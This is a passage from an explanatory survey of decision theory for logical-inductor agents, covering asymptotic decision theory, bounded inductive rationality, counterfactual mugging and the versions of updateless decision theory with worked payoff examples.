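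ADT can also one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor. In one version, the predictor puts up to $1,000,000 in the first box, in proportion to the probability it assigns to the agent one-boxing, and two-boxing adds $1,000. The correct embedder inserts a strategy into both the agent's place and the predictor's calculations. Even a weak predictor can foresee what "always one-box" will do, so that strategy gets $1,000,000 and "always two-box" gets $1,000. The optimizer for this embedder learns to copy "always one-box". If ADT comes to use this embedder, it also one-boxes. It never gets the $1,001,000 payoff for two-boxing when the predictor expects one-boxing, which teaches an exploring agent to two-box.

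A researcher who revived ADT in 2018 gave a 90% chance that it also refuses XOR blackmail and succeeds in Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay afterwards.

ADT does not pay in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, someone asks the agent for money if a coin lands one way, and if it lands the other way, rewards the agent only if it would have paid when asked. If the coin is logical, such as a digit of pi, and stage $n$ has already computed the result, an accurate embedder includes the losing result. Inserting "always pay" can change a predictor's forecast but not the digit, so paying looks like a pure loss. A commenter suggested using little computation to choose a strategy and much more to carry it out, but found this somewhat unsatisfying because nothing determines how much less computation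 to use.

### What optimism costs

The optimism works only because the list of embedders is finite. Suppose the list were infinite and the agent could press a button. In the first embedder, the button gives 1 unit of utility on every press. In the second, it gives an electric shock on the first press and 1 unit on every press after that. In the third, it gives two shocks before the rewards begin, and so on. In fact, the button always gives a shock. Each shock rules out another embedder, but there is always one left in which the rewards start on the next press, so the agent presses forever. One commenter thought a penalty on complicated embedders might solve this, as similar penalties do in some learning algorithms with infinitely many options.

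ADT also optimizes each choice separately. It has no natural way to handle sequences in which an early choice affects later options, and most real environments involve such sequences.

### The disputed optimality theorem

The original paper on ADT included a theorem that the optimizer for an embedder does at least as well there, on average in the long run, as any strategy $a$ on its list:

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\bigl(F_n(a) - F_n(m_F)\bigr) \le 0.$$

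The theorem applied only when payoffs varied continuously with the agent's behavior and every listed strategy converged to fixed probabilities. It did not cover even the task of predicting a sequence of bits.

In 2018 the researcher who revived the theory claimed that the theorem was false. In the claimed counterexample, the agent takes either a plain box or a shiny box, and the shiny box is itself worth $10 to the agent. A predictor works out which box the optimizer would take and puts $1,000 in the other.

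Let $s$ be the probability that the optimizer takes the shiny box. The strategy "always take the plain box" then averages $1000s$ dollars, and "always take the shiny box" averages $10 + 1000(1-s)$. As the optimizer becomes more likely to take one box, the other becomes more valuable, so it settles at $s = 0.505$, where both strategies average $505. The optimizer itself never gets the $1,000 and averages $5.05, about a hundredth of what either strategy averages. Its estimates are correct throughout, since the box it leaves behind does contain $1,000 every time.

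A commenter later argued that this example does not apply to the original theorem. The theorem is about the limit of the agent's behavior as a smoothing parameter goes to zero, and there may be no program that computes this limit. An embedder is a program, so the predictor inside it may be unable to compute which box the agent takes. The researcher accepted this argument but pointed to an error elsewhere in the proof.

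The error shows up in a game with no hostile predictor, in which the agent scores 1 if it makes the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Each constant strategy scores 1. The original optimizer mixes these two equally good strategies half and half, so the moves match only half the time and it scores 0.5. The proof had assumed that mixing equally good strategies would not lower the agent's score. The commenter agreed that this was an error. The boxes may therefore not refute the original theorem, but its proof still fails.

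### Fair and regret-free problems

No decision theory can do well when the environment punishes agents for using it, so a claim of optimality needs a definition of a fair problem. The original paper defined a problem as fair if agents that take the same action always get the same payoff. The two-box problem is fair by this definition, since anyone who takes the plain box gets whatever is in it, even though the predictor fills the boxes to spite one particular agent.

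The proposed replacement was to call an embedder $F$ regret-free if, for every other embedder $G$,

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \bigl[E_n(F_n(m_F)) - E_n(F_n(m_G))\bigr] \ge 0.$$

In a regret-free problem $F$, an agent that optimizes for $F$ would not do better in $F$ by behaving as though it lived in $G$. The two-box problem is not regret-free, because an agent that falsely believes only the plain box ever pays would always take it and average $505. If the predictor instead forecasts whichever agent is inserted, every agent gets either nothing or $10, and the problem becomes regret-free.

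This definition is still too generous, because a regret-free problem can punish some other decision theory. Defining fairness relative to each agent would remove that bias, but a reasonable game could then count as unfair to a very simple agent. The researcher conjectured that if every embedder on the list is regret-free, ADT should do as well in the long run as the optimizer for any embedder that keeps passing the reality filter.

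### The game of chicken

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Researchers had set ADT aside for some time because they thought it would crash into its own copy. Their argument relied on an embedder whose opponent adapts to the agent's strategy. This opponent learns to swerve against "always go straight", so the embedder scores very well. Both copies would act on that score and go straight.

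The 2018 revival withdrew this objection because it had treated two different opponents as the same. The real opponent has the same list of three embedders as the agent, whereas the adapting opponent considers only one. If the copies kept crashing, that one embedder would keep assigning the agent the payoff for beating a driver who swerves, and the filter would remove it for being wrong every time. Both of the other embedders favor swerving, so the agents cannot settle into crashing forever.

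A commenter revived the objection with an embedder that treats the agent's own program differently from "always go straight" even when the two behave identically. The embedder reproduces the real game when given the agent's program, so it passes the filter, but the opponent still swerves when it is given "always go straight". The original paper's continuity condition rules this out by requiring that two agents whose behavior converges get payoffs that converge. The commenter concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT is allowed to consider discontinuous embedders.

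Another version of the game does refute the conjecture. Swerving pays 0.8, going straight past a driver who swerves pays 1, and a crash pays nothing. The agent plays an identical agent and can swerve, go straight, or use a random number generator that makes it swerve 90% of the time. It has two embedders:

- The copy embedder inserts the chosen strategy into both cars. The best strategy there is to swerve 90% of the time, which averages $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.
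- The delusion embedder inserts the strategy into the agent's own car and leaves the opponent as it is. If the opponent swerves 90% of the time, going straight averages 0.9.

Both embedders pass the reality filter, because inserting the agent's own program into either one gives the real game. An agent that relied on the copy embedder would give the delusion embedder a higher score and start to use it. But its identical opponent would do so on the same rounds. As they use the delusion embedder more, they swerve less, and its score falls. The two embedders' scores are equal when the agents use the delusion embedder on 10% of rounds, since they then swerve $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time. On those 10% of rounds, both go straight and crash. The average payoff is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, compared with 0.81 for always using the copy embedder.

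### A repair that works under extra conditions

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) repairs this with stricter filters. The delusion embedder's score of 0.81 comes from inserting "go straight" while the opponent carries on as usual. But given that the real agent has chosen to act on this embedder, so has its copy, and the payoff is 0. The post therefore also requires

$$P_n(D = m_F)\,\bigl|E_n(F_n(m_F)) - E_n(F_n(D) \mid D = m_F)\bigr|$$

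to be small, where $D = m_F$ means that the agent has picked $F$ on this round. The first expectation treats the action as causal decision theory does, and the second treats it as evidence, so the test is whether the two theories agree about $F$.

A conditional expectation alone would bring back the wealthy trader's futarchy exploit. The post multiplies this expectation by the probability that the agent picks $F$, so that a nonsensical conditional does no harm when the choice is very unlikely. In the game above, the product for the delusion embedder is $0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.081$. As the tolerance shrinks, the share of rounds on which the agent can pick this embedder goes to zero. The post strengthens the reality filter in the same way, so that an embedder must be right about what happens under each choice the agent might plausibly make, not only on average.

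With both filters, the agent provably does as well in the long run as the optimizer for the true embedder. If the agent is fairly likely to pick some other embedder, that embedder must score at least as high as the true one, and the filters make this score match what the agent gets when it picks that embedder. Averaged over its choices, the agent therefore gets at least the true embedder's score.

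However, the proof assumes that the true embedder passes both filters, that the inductor's errors about the real utility average out to zero, and that its errors about what the true embedder's optimizer would earn do too. The last assumption can fail if evidence about that optimizer arrives too rarely.

Even with a finite list, it is hard to guarantee that the true embedder passes. The inductor's error about it and the tolerance both go to zero, but the error might shrink more slowly than any computable rate. Adding embedders over time makes this worse. If the agent adds one per round, the tolerance has to shrink faster than $1/n$, which makes it easier to exclude the true one by mistake.

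The repair also doesn't guarantee one-boxing in Agent Simulates Predictor. Suppose an embedder inserts a strategy only at the moment of choosing and keeps the forecast about the real agent. If the agent always one-boxes, two-boxing earns $1,001,000 under this embedder, which beats the $1,000,000 available under an embedder that also inserts the strategy into the predictor. Under the original filter the loss would be small, because two-boxing on one round in a thousand is enough to make the two scores equal. But the new filters don't remove the first embedder either, since the weak predictor's forecast is a known number that stays the same whatever the agent finally does. The theorem then guarantees that the agent does as well as the first embedder's optimizer, which two-boxes.

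### Separate predictions for each action

ADT needs someone to supply the embedders. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen instead has the inductor's traders learn the consequences of actions directly. On each round, every trader receives each possible action as an extra input and places bets for that action. The market computes separate prices for each action, and the agent uses them to calculate each action's expected utility and takes the action with the highest. The traders then gain or lose only on the bets they made for the action the agent took.

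The scheme doesn't condition on the action, so the agent never divides by a tiny probability. But traders still lose money on a wrong bet about an action only if the agent takes that action. In the five-and-ten problem, a wealthy trader could bet accurately when given 5 and bet on a payoff of zero when given 10. The agent would then take 5, so the market would score only the accurate bets. Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from false counterfactuals of this kind and offered it as a natural baseline.

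Nisan Stiennon's proposal, in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, keeps exploration but makes it predictable to the predictor. An early stage of the inductor decides when to explore and also scores the actions. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has enough time to foresee this exploration, so the agent learns that one-boxing yields more. However, the scores don't use what the inductor learns later. If two-boxing sometimes earns a bonus, and only a later stage of the inductor can predict when, the agent can't take advantage of it.

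Conditioning the early stage's beliefs on all of the later stage's information would not help, because that information also reveals too much about what the agent will do. Stiennon borrowed an idea from differential privacy, which studies how to release useful information from a dataset without revealing facts about individuals. The aim was to build a variable that keeps as much of the later stage's information as possible while being independent, under the early stage's beliefs, of the agent's action. By conditioning on this variable, the agent could learn about the bonus without learning its own choice.

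Stiennon stated a theorem that such agents do about as well as any constant action, then added a notice that the article has major flaws. The theorem and examples work only with a different measure of how much knowledge the variable keeps. They also depend heavily on which information the designer chooses by hand. Stiennon had hoped that the inductor's traders could eventually make that choice.

### Bounded inductive rationality

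*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that does not estimate what reward it would have received for actions it didn't take. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. On each round it chooses an option and states the reward it expects, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Only the chosen option has a reward.

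A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. It can be any program within some limit on computing time. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends on a round that counts as a test. The hypothesis's record is the total reward received on its tests minus the total reward it promised on them.

An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

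- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many rounds, its record must go to minus infinity along those rounds.

Under the coverage condition, an agent can keep turning down a better offer only if it keeps finding that the offer is false. Suppose an agent always takes 5 in the five-and-ten problem and estimates 0.5. The hypothesis "take 10 and get 1" then outbids it on every round. The hypothesis's record stays at 0 whether or not the agent tests it, because the promise comes true in any test, so the agent violates the condition. A BRIA must therefore raise its estimate to 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take 10 on nearly every round.

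The same argument covers options that the agent can't evaluate exactly. Suppose it can take either a known amount $x$ or the value of a distant binary digit of pi. The hypothesis "take $x$ and get $x$" is always accurate. If the digits are unpredictable enough, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns on average about 0.01 more per test than it promised, so its record rises without limit. The agent must believe both hypotheses, as well as those that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so its estimate must end up at least as high as the larger of $x$ and 0.5. It can earn that much only by taking $x$ when $x$ is above 0.5 and the digit when $x$ is below 0.5.

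Oesterheld and colleagues explain why comparing hypotheses by their average reward on tests isn't enough. The agent might test a good hypothesis mostly on rounds where every option is poor, and a bad one on rounds where every option is good. Comparing the reward from each test with the reward the hypothesis promised for that round removes this bias. Exploration had a related problem in XOR blackmail.

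### Building such an agent with auctions

The existence proof uses an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Hypotheses also receive small allowances, for example $1/(n i^2)$ on round $n$ for the $i$th hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so one that has lost everything eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance per round goes to zero and limits how much the agent can overestimate. In the first million rounds, all the allowances together add up to less than 24 units.

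Unlike a wealthy trader, a wealthy hypothesis can't keep the agent away from a good option, because no hypothesis can bid against an option. A hypothesis that favors 5 can outbid "take 10 and get 1" only by promising more than taking 5 pays, and it then loses money each time it wins. Once "take 10 and get 1" has more than 50 cents, it outbids any honest hypothesis that recommends 5, earns a dollar, and can afford to win from then on.

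A hypothesis may take a very long time to save up the 50 cents. With the allowances above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds if it had no other income. Like the logical induction criterion, the theory guarantees good behavior only in the limit. The auction takes only slightly more time to run than the hypotheses it covers, but a BRIA can never run within their time limit. If it did, one hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option with a promise of 1, and never be tested.

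### How testing differs from exploring

A BRIA still has to try things that may turn out badly, but unlike LIEDT and LICDT, it doesn't have to keep taking every action. It only has to test hypotheses whose promised reward is higher than the reward it expects. If the actual rewards fall short of those promised, it can stop following the hypothesis, except for increasingly rare retests. It never has to try an action that no hypothesis recommends.

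However, the class of hypotheses contains every efficient program, including one that recommends overwriting the agent's source code and promises a reward of 1. The agent must keep testing that hypothesis forever. The theory considers only the reward on the current round, so, like the earlier work on exploration, it does not account for irreversible mistakes.

The more important difference is that a test can be predictable, whereas an exploration step in LIEDT or LICDT cannot. Oesterheld and colleagues object to making rationality depend on randomness, partly because an agent might not always have access to randomness. They also show that minimizing regret, which is the goal of many learning algorithms and a common reason for randomizing, can lead to bad choices. Regret is the gap between the reward the agent received and the reward the best untaken option would have given.

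Their example is a form of Newcomb's problem in which $p$ is the probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays $1/4 + p/2$, and two-boxing pays $p/4$ more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because two-boxing would have paid 1. An agent that always two-boxes earns 0.25 and has no regret. Minimizing regret would therefore mean choosing the policy with the lowest reward.

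### Newcomb-like problems and games

If a BRIA can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain amount whenever it is chosen, the BRIA earns at least that amount on average in the long run. One-boxing against a perfect predictor guarantees the large sum, so a BRIA learns to one-box. In the problem with the plain and shiny boxes, the shiny one guarantees $10, about twice what ADT's optimizer gets. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally make the choices evidential decision theory recommends. BRIAs would also pay the perfect XOR blackmailer, since paying after receiving a letter guarantees the smaller loss.

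When the predictor is fallible, the BRIA criterion permits one-boxing but doesn't require it, because the agent may test hypotheses either by surprise or on rounds that the predictor can foresee. In the earlier version, the first box holds up to 10 units and the second holds 1. Suppose an agent normally one-boxes for about 9 units, and the hypothesis "two-box and get 9.5" outbids this. If the agent tests the hypothesis by surprise, the first box is full, the promise comes true and the agent has to start two-boxing. If it tests on rounds that the predictor can foresee, the first box is nearly empty and the hypothesis falls about 9 units short each time, so the agent can reject it and keep one-boxing.

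Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing against each other can converge to practically any pattern of play that gives each more than its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, so the agents can learn to cooperate, whereas many other learning rules necessarily end in mutual defection.

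In this construction, the agents cooperate on most rounds and set aside a few for tests. When one agent tests the hypothesis "defect and get 4", the other defects on the same round. The tester gets 1 instead of 4, which discredits the hypothesis. The agents look only at the current round's reward, so the usual explanation, that players cooperate for fear of later retaliation, doesn't apply.

The theorem shows what can happen, and its proof sets up the two agents to coordinate their tests. The result gives no reason to expect that agents built separately would learn to cooperate. It also allows lopsided outcomes, such as one agent always cooperating while the other defects on 60% of rounds, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 3.6 respectively. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether their agents' play tends towards the standard equilibria of game theory. They also conjecture that a logical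 inductor with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build a BRIA, which would connect the theory back to LIEDT.

### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

Work that began in 2026 questions whether an agent built on a logical inductor needs a separate rule for choosing. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* considers a predictor connected to a device that acts on the world, and defines an action as a belief that is more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because believing it makes it happen. A goal is something the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" counts, but "the sun will rise" doesn't, because it will happen whatever the predictor does.

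The definition of an action is too broad, since believing "I will be hydrated" may also make it come true. The post therefore keeps only a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that captures everything the predictor knows about how its beliefs affect the device. A newer, unfinished series by the same author is intended to develop these ideas with logical inductors, which can form accurate beliefs about their own beliefs. The hope is to develop a new kind of game theory in which actions and payoffs emerge from what agents believe, instead of being defined as part of the game.

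This kind of agent doesn't need to compare counterfactuals, so it doesn't need to explore. But it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because "I take 5" and "I take 10" are both self-fulfilling, and a predictor that is sure of either will be right. The series accepts this and suggests that an inductor whose wealthy trader makes it take 5 has a strong preference for 5. On this view, the stated utility function doesn't describe the agent, and a designer who wants it to take 10 should change the order in which the inductor lists its traders.

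That may be a reasonable way to describe an existing agent, but it is of little use to someone who wants to build one that takes the better option without knowing in advance which it is. The series also raises the difficulty that, if an agent's sense of having a choice comes from uncertainty about what it will do, an inductor loses that sense as its beliefs settle. A participant in the online discussion *Some thoughts* felt that logical induction is still too general to identify the parts of agency that matter in practice.

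## The conflict between learning logical facts and committing to a policy

Most of the agents described so far act on their latest beliefs, and much of the work on them is meant to make those beliefs more accurate. But in some problems an agent earns less because it knows more, which *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats as the second obstacle. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, the bet that asymptotic decision theory turns down.

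### Paying after a lost coin toss

A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the rules and asks for the money. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, about five months before Wei Dai's first post on updateless decision theory.

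Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects $0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$ dollars, and an agent that would refuse expects nothing. After tails, the agent can no longer win the $10,000, and paying just costs it $100. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page notes that causal and evidential agents both refuse at this point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A causal agent refuses because paying can't change how the coin landed, and an evidential agent refuses because it has already seen the coin, so paying gives it no evidence about the result.

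Almost everyone agrees that an agent that can commit to a policy before the coin toss should do so, but they disagree about what it should do if it never had the chance.

### A coin made of arithmetic

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each parity about a 50% probability, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to it, as before. The digit is 8, so an agent that has computed it knows that the world where it receives $10,000 is logically impossible.

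An agent using LIEDT or LICDT refuses to pay. Once the deductive process has proved that the digit is even, the price of "the digit is odd" falls to 0, so the expected utility is −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. If the agent had decided using an earlier stage of the same inductor, which still priced both parities at about 50 cents, it would have chosen to pay.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes the conflict from the point of view of the agent's designer. The designer has to write the program before anyone knows the digit, but the agent can compute it by the time it gets the offer. A designer who gives each parity a 50% chance would probably want the program to pay even when it has a proof that it has lost.

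Paying does better over a long run of digits, even though it may seem strange to give up money for the sake of a world that could never have existed. If odd and even digits are equally common, an agent that pays averages $4,950 per round and one that refuses averages $0.

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. Nesov's predictor runs the agent's program but replaces the step that computes the digit with the false answer. Dai objected that the result may depend on arbitrary details of the predictor's method, although the result is definite if the predictor merely tells a copy of the agent that the digit is even.

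### Garrabrant's hidden bit

Garrabrant's version of the problem is designed for logical inductors. The agent takes 5 or 10. There is also a bit $b_n$, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent knows the bit, but the predictor doesn't. Leaving out a scale factor, the utility is

$$U_n = A_n + 100\, b_n\, Q_n(A_n = 5 \mid b_n = 0),$$

where $Q_n$ gives the probabilities of the predictor's own logical inductor. This inductor is far more powerful than the agent's, except that it learns each bit only long afterwards. The predictor also knows exactly what the agent would do if given either value of the bit. When the bit is 1, the agent therefore gets a bonus of 100 if it would have taken the 5 on seeing a 0.

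The bits are statements that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute, and their truth values are set at random, so strictly speaking they are coin tosses, not logical facts. But like theorems, they reach the agent through its deductive process, and the inductor treats both the same way.

The agent has four possible policies.

| Action if $b_n = 0$ | Action if $b_n = 1$ | Payoff if $b_n = 0$ | Payoff if $b_n = 1$ | Average |
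|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy is to take the 5 only when the bit is 0. A logical-inductor agent instead converges to taking the 10 every time, except on exploration steps. When the bit is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so the agent earns 5 more by taking the 10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done on seeing a 0, which its current action can't affect, so it again earns 5 more by taking the 10.

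Exploration doesn't correct this if the actions the agent explores under the two values of the bit are unrelated. Every time the agent explores the 5, it finds that it earned 5 less. It needs to learn how its behavior after a 0 affects its payoff after a 1, but it never observes both in the same round.

Exploring agents did badly in Newcomb's problem because the predictor couldn't foresee exploration steps, but this predictor foresees them perfectly. If the agent didn't know the bit either, it would find that taking the 5 pays $5 + 0.5 \times 100 = 55$ on average and taking the 10 pays 10, so it would learn to take the 5. Learning the bit therefore reduces its average payoff from 55 to 10, although an agent that used the bit well would average 57.5.

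Garrabrant argued that this contrived problem has the same structure as keeping a secret. Someone who sometimes has secrets may refuse to answer certain questions even when they have nothing to hide, for the same reason that Alice hides even a low card in the card game. Refusing can seem rude, and it gains them nothing when they have no secret. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* (2024) reports that Garrabrant never answers questions about which team he is on when he plays the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf.

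Garrabrant's other example is poker. If a player makes large bets only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold. Betting heavily on a weak hand can be worthwhile, even if it loses money on average with that hand, because opponents will then call the same bet when the hand is strong.

### Three versions of updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory solves the problem when the agent learns the bit by observation. Dai revised the theory twice, and the versions differ in what the agent chooses. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally defines the first two.

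**UDT 1.0** chooses one output at a time. On receiving an input $X$, it gives each possible output $Y$ the score

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X, Y, E)\, U(E)$$

and returns the output with the highest score. $E$ is a complete history of everything the agent cares about, and $M(X,Y,E)$ is the probability of that history if the agent's program returns $Y$ on input $X$. The sum includes histories in which the agent never receives $X$. The input therefore tells the agent which output it is choosing, but doesn't rule out any histories.

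In the hidden-bit problem, taking the 5 on seeing a 0 is worth 47.5 more in expectation, evaluated in advance, than taking the 10, because it loses 5 in half of the cases and gains 100 in the other half. On seeing a 1, taking the 10 is worth 2.5 more than taking the 5. UDT 1.0 therefore finds the best policy, even though it considers the two inputs separately.

**UDT 1.1** chooses a whole policy $f$, which assigns an output to every input. It picks the policy with the highest

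$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

and then returns $f(X)$ for whatever input arrives.

Dai had assumed that good policies would follow from good individual choices, but found a counterexample. Someone copies an agent and gives the two copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose option A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. A UDT 1.0 agent that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either option, so both copies may break the tie in the same way and get nothing. UDT 1.1 can choose the policy "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2", which both copies then follow.

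Choosing a whole policy takes a huge amount of computation. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 histories, and there are about $10^{308}$ policies to compare. The agent also needs to know from the start how well each policy would do. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* objects that discussions of updatelessness put an enormous amount of information about the environment into the agent's initial beliefs without explaining where it comes from.

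**UDT 2**, which Dai described in 2011 and later republished in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, chooses both a program to turn into and how long to think before doing so. Dai's motivating example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has vastly more computing time than the other. The faster player is likely to simulate the slower one, treat its move as a known fact, and defect. Dai wanted both players to stop thinking early enough to avoid this, and to turn into a program that cooperates only if the other player has made the same change.

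An agent using UDT 2 would periodically stop its mathematical reasoning and ask which program it would be best to become now. One option is to keep thinking and ask again later. Dai never made the proposal precise and was not very happy with it when republishing it.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski argues that UDT 2 doesn't really avoid updating, because thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that proves the 10,000th digit of pi is even changes its probabilities just as it would after seeing a coin land tails. If it proves this before choosing a program, it will choose one that refuses to pay. UDT 1.0 and 1.1 don't address this problem, since they assume $M$ is already available and don't specify how much computation produced it.

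An agent could respond by choosing its policy early, but a logical inductor's early beliefs may be very poor. Demski says that for UDT 2 to work, those beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent doesn't commit to a policy too soon. Demski still thought it worth being updateless about observations, but was uncomfortable treating logical facts so differently.

### Who gains from being updateless

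Updateless reasoning doesn't always require the agent to give something up. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes problems by who benefits. In all-upside problems, the agent making the decision gains. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, an agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 by ignoring what it could work out about the prediction. In mixed-upside problems such as counterfactual mugging, only other possible versions of the agent gain, and the agent making the decision no longer believes they exist. The hidden-bit problem is also mixed-upside, because the agent that sees a 0 gives up 5 for a version of itself that sees a 1.

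A commenter objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent's choice can make its own situation impossible, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging exists whether it pays or not. Demski agreed, but thought the more important difference was whether the benefit depends on the agent's prior. One-boxing against a predictor that foresees it is an improvement under any prior, but paying in counterfactual mugging is a gamble that is worthwhile only if the agent's initial probability of winning was above 1/101.

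The prior also has to cover other predictors the agent might have met. Suppose the agent was equally likely to meet the predictor from counterfactual mugging or one that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that would pay then expects $2,475, and one that would refuse expects $5,000.

Chris Leong and the forum user cousin_it independently proposed a variant that is harder to classify. As LessWrong describes it, the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that would pay after either result gains $9,900 however the coin lands, while one that would always refuse gets nothing, so paying is the better policy under any prior. Yet once the agent has seen the coin, paying still costs it $100 and benefits the version of it that saw the other side.

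Mixed-upside reasoning can also become very expensive. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case where the predictor returns a week later with the same offer, based on the same coin toss. An agent that still uses its original 50% probability has as much reason to pay this time, and every week after, as it did the first time. After a year it will have paid $5,200 over a single coin toss that it knew all along had landed tails.

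Demski expected all-upside problems to have a cleaner solution than mixed-upside ones. Asymptotic decision theory was meant to handle only all-upside problems, while policy selection handles some of both kinds. One option would be to combine a method that solves all-upside problems completely with another that has weaker guarantees for mixed-upside ones.

Another commenter argued that anything less than full updatelessness is a waste of time, because an agent that could choose today to become one that pays tomorrow would do so. Demski replied that full updatelessness might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, since it's unclear what an agent's real prior about mathematics would be. Demski later said the distinction was still useful for thinking, but that solving the two kinds of problem separately hadn't yet led to significant progress.

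### How ignorant to be

To pay in a logical counterfactual mugging, the agent must ignore the answer but keep enough knowledge to understand the offer. Demski asks what this means when the coin flip is replaced by the question of whether a large number is prime. Many quick tests give some information about whether the number is prime without settling it, and it isn't clear how many the agent should use before choosing its policy.

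Suppose the predictor picks a 300-digit number at random. It asks for $100 if the number is composite, and pays $10,000 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid if it were composite. The number is composite but has no factor below 100. The value of the policy of paying changes sign three times as the agent learns more.

| What the agent has worked out | Chance that the number is prime | Value of paying |
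|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it assumes even odds | 50% | +$4,950 |
| How rare primes of this size are | 0.145% | −$85 |
| That the number has no prime factor below 100 | 1.2% | +$22 |
| The result of a full test | 0% | −$100 |

The agent shouldn't use the last row, because it would then never pay when it had lost. The first row seems to reflect too little knowledge, because it greatly overestimates how common primes are. Updateless decision theory doesn't determine which of the other two rows to use, and they give opposite answers.

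One commenter suggested using the predictor's ignorance instead of the agent's own. The commenter imagined a predictor that offers $100 if the second prime number is 4, but only to an agent that would pay $1 if it is not. The commenter thought the agent should consider how the predictor chose that statement. Demski objected that an agent that adopted the predictor's beliefs would give up money for the sake of outcomes it had always thought incredibly unlikely.

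The commenter came to agree that the agent probably shouldn't pay, but pointed out that how the predictor chooses the statement still matters. If the predictor deliberately searches for complicated false statements, the agent shouldn't pay even when it is unsure whether they are true. But if a fair process picks true and false statements equally often, it might make sense to pay even when the statement is obviously absurd, as part of a policy that does well on average.

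*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024) proposes letting the agent's early self think about a question only for a time proportional to the question's length. Its author would refuse to pay over the third digit of pi but would pay over the trillionth, and the limit is meant to separate such cases. Writing "1,000,000,000,000" takes only 13 digits, which doesn't allow nearly enough time to compute that digit of pi. An agent following this rule wouldn't pay over the parity of 206,892,346, because anyone who reads the number can see that it is even.

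Under this rule, the answer can depend on how the predictor phrases the question. If the predictor specifies the billionth digit by saying "1+1+1" and so on for months, the agent has time to compute the digit and keeps its money. The rule doesn't settle the primality example either. It lets the agent check a 300-digit number for some small factors, but how many it can check depends on a constant of proportionality that the rule doesn't specify.

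### When the agent can't tell that the coin is hard

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* spent a couple of days building an exact model of counterfactual mugging with a logical coin, using proof search instead of probabilities. Let $C$ be the mathematical statement that serves as the coin. The agent can search only through short proofs. Proofs of medium length are enough to simulate the agent completely, but settling $C$ takes a long proof. The payoffs are as follows:

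- If $C$ is true and the agent pays, it gets −100.
- If $C$ is false and there is a medium-length proof of "if $C$ is true, the agent pays", it gets 10,000.
- Otherwise it gets 0.

For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would get if $C$ were true and what it would get if $C$ were false. It adds the two amounts and takes the action with the highest total.

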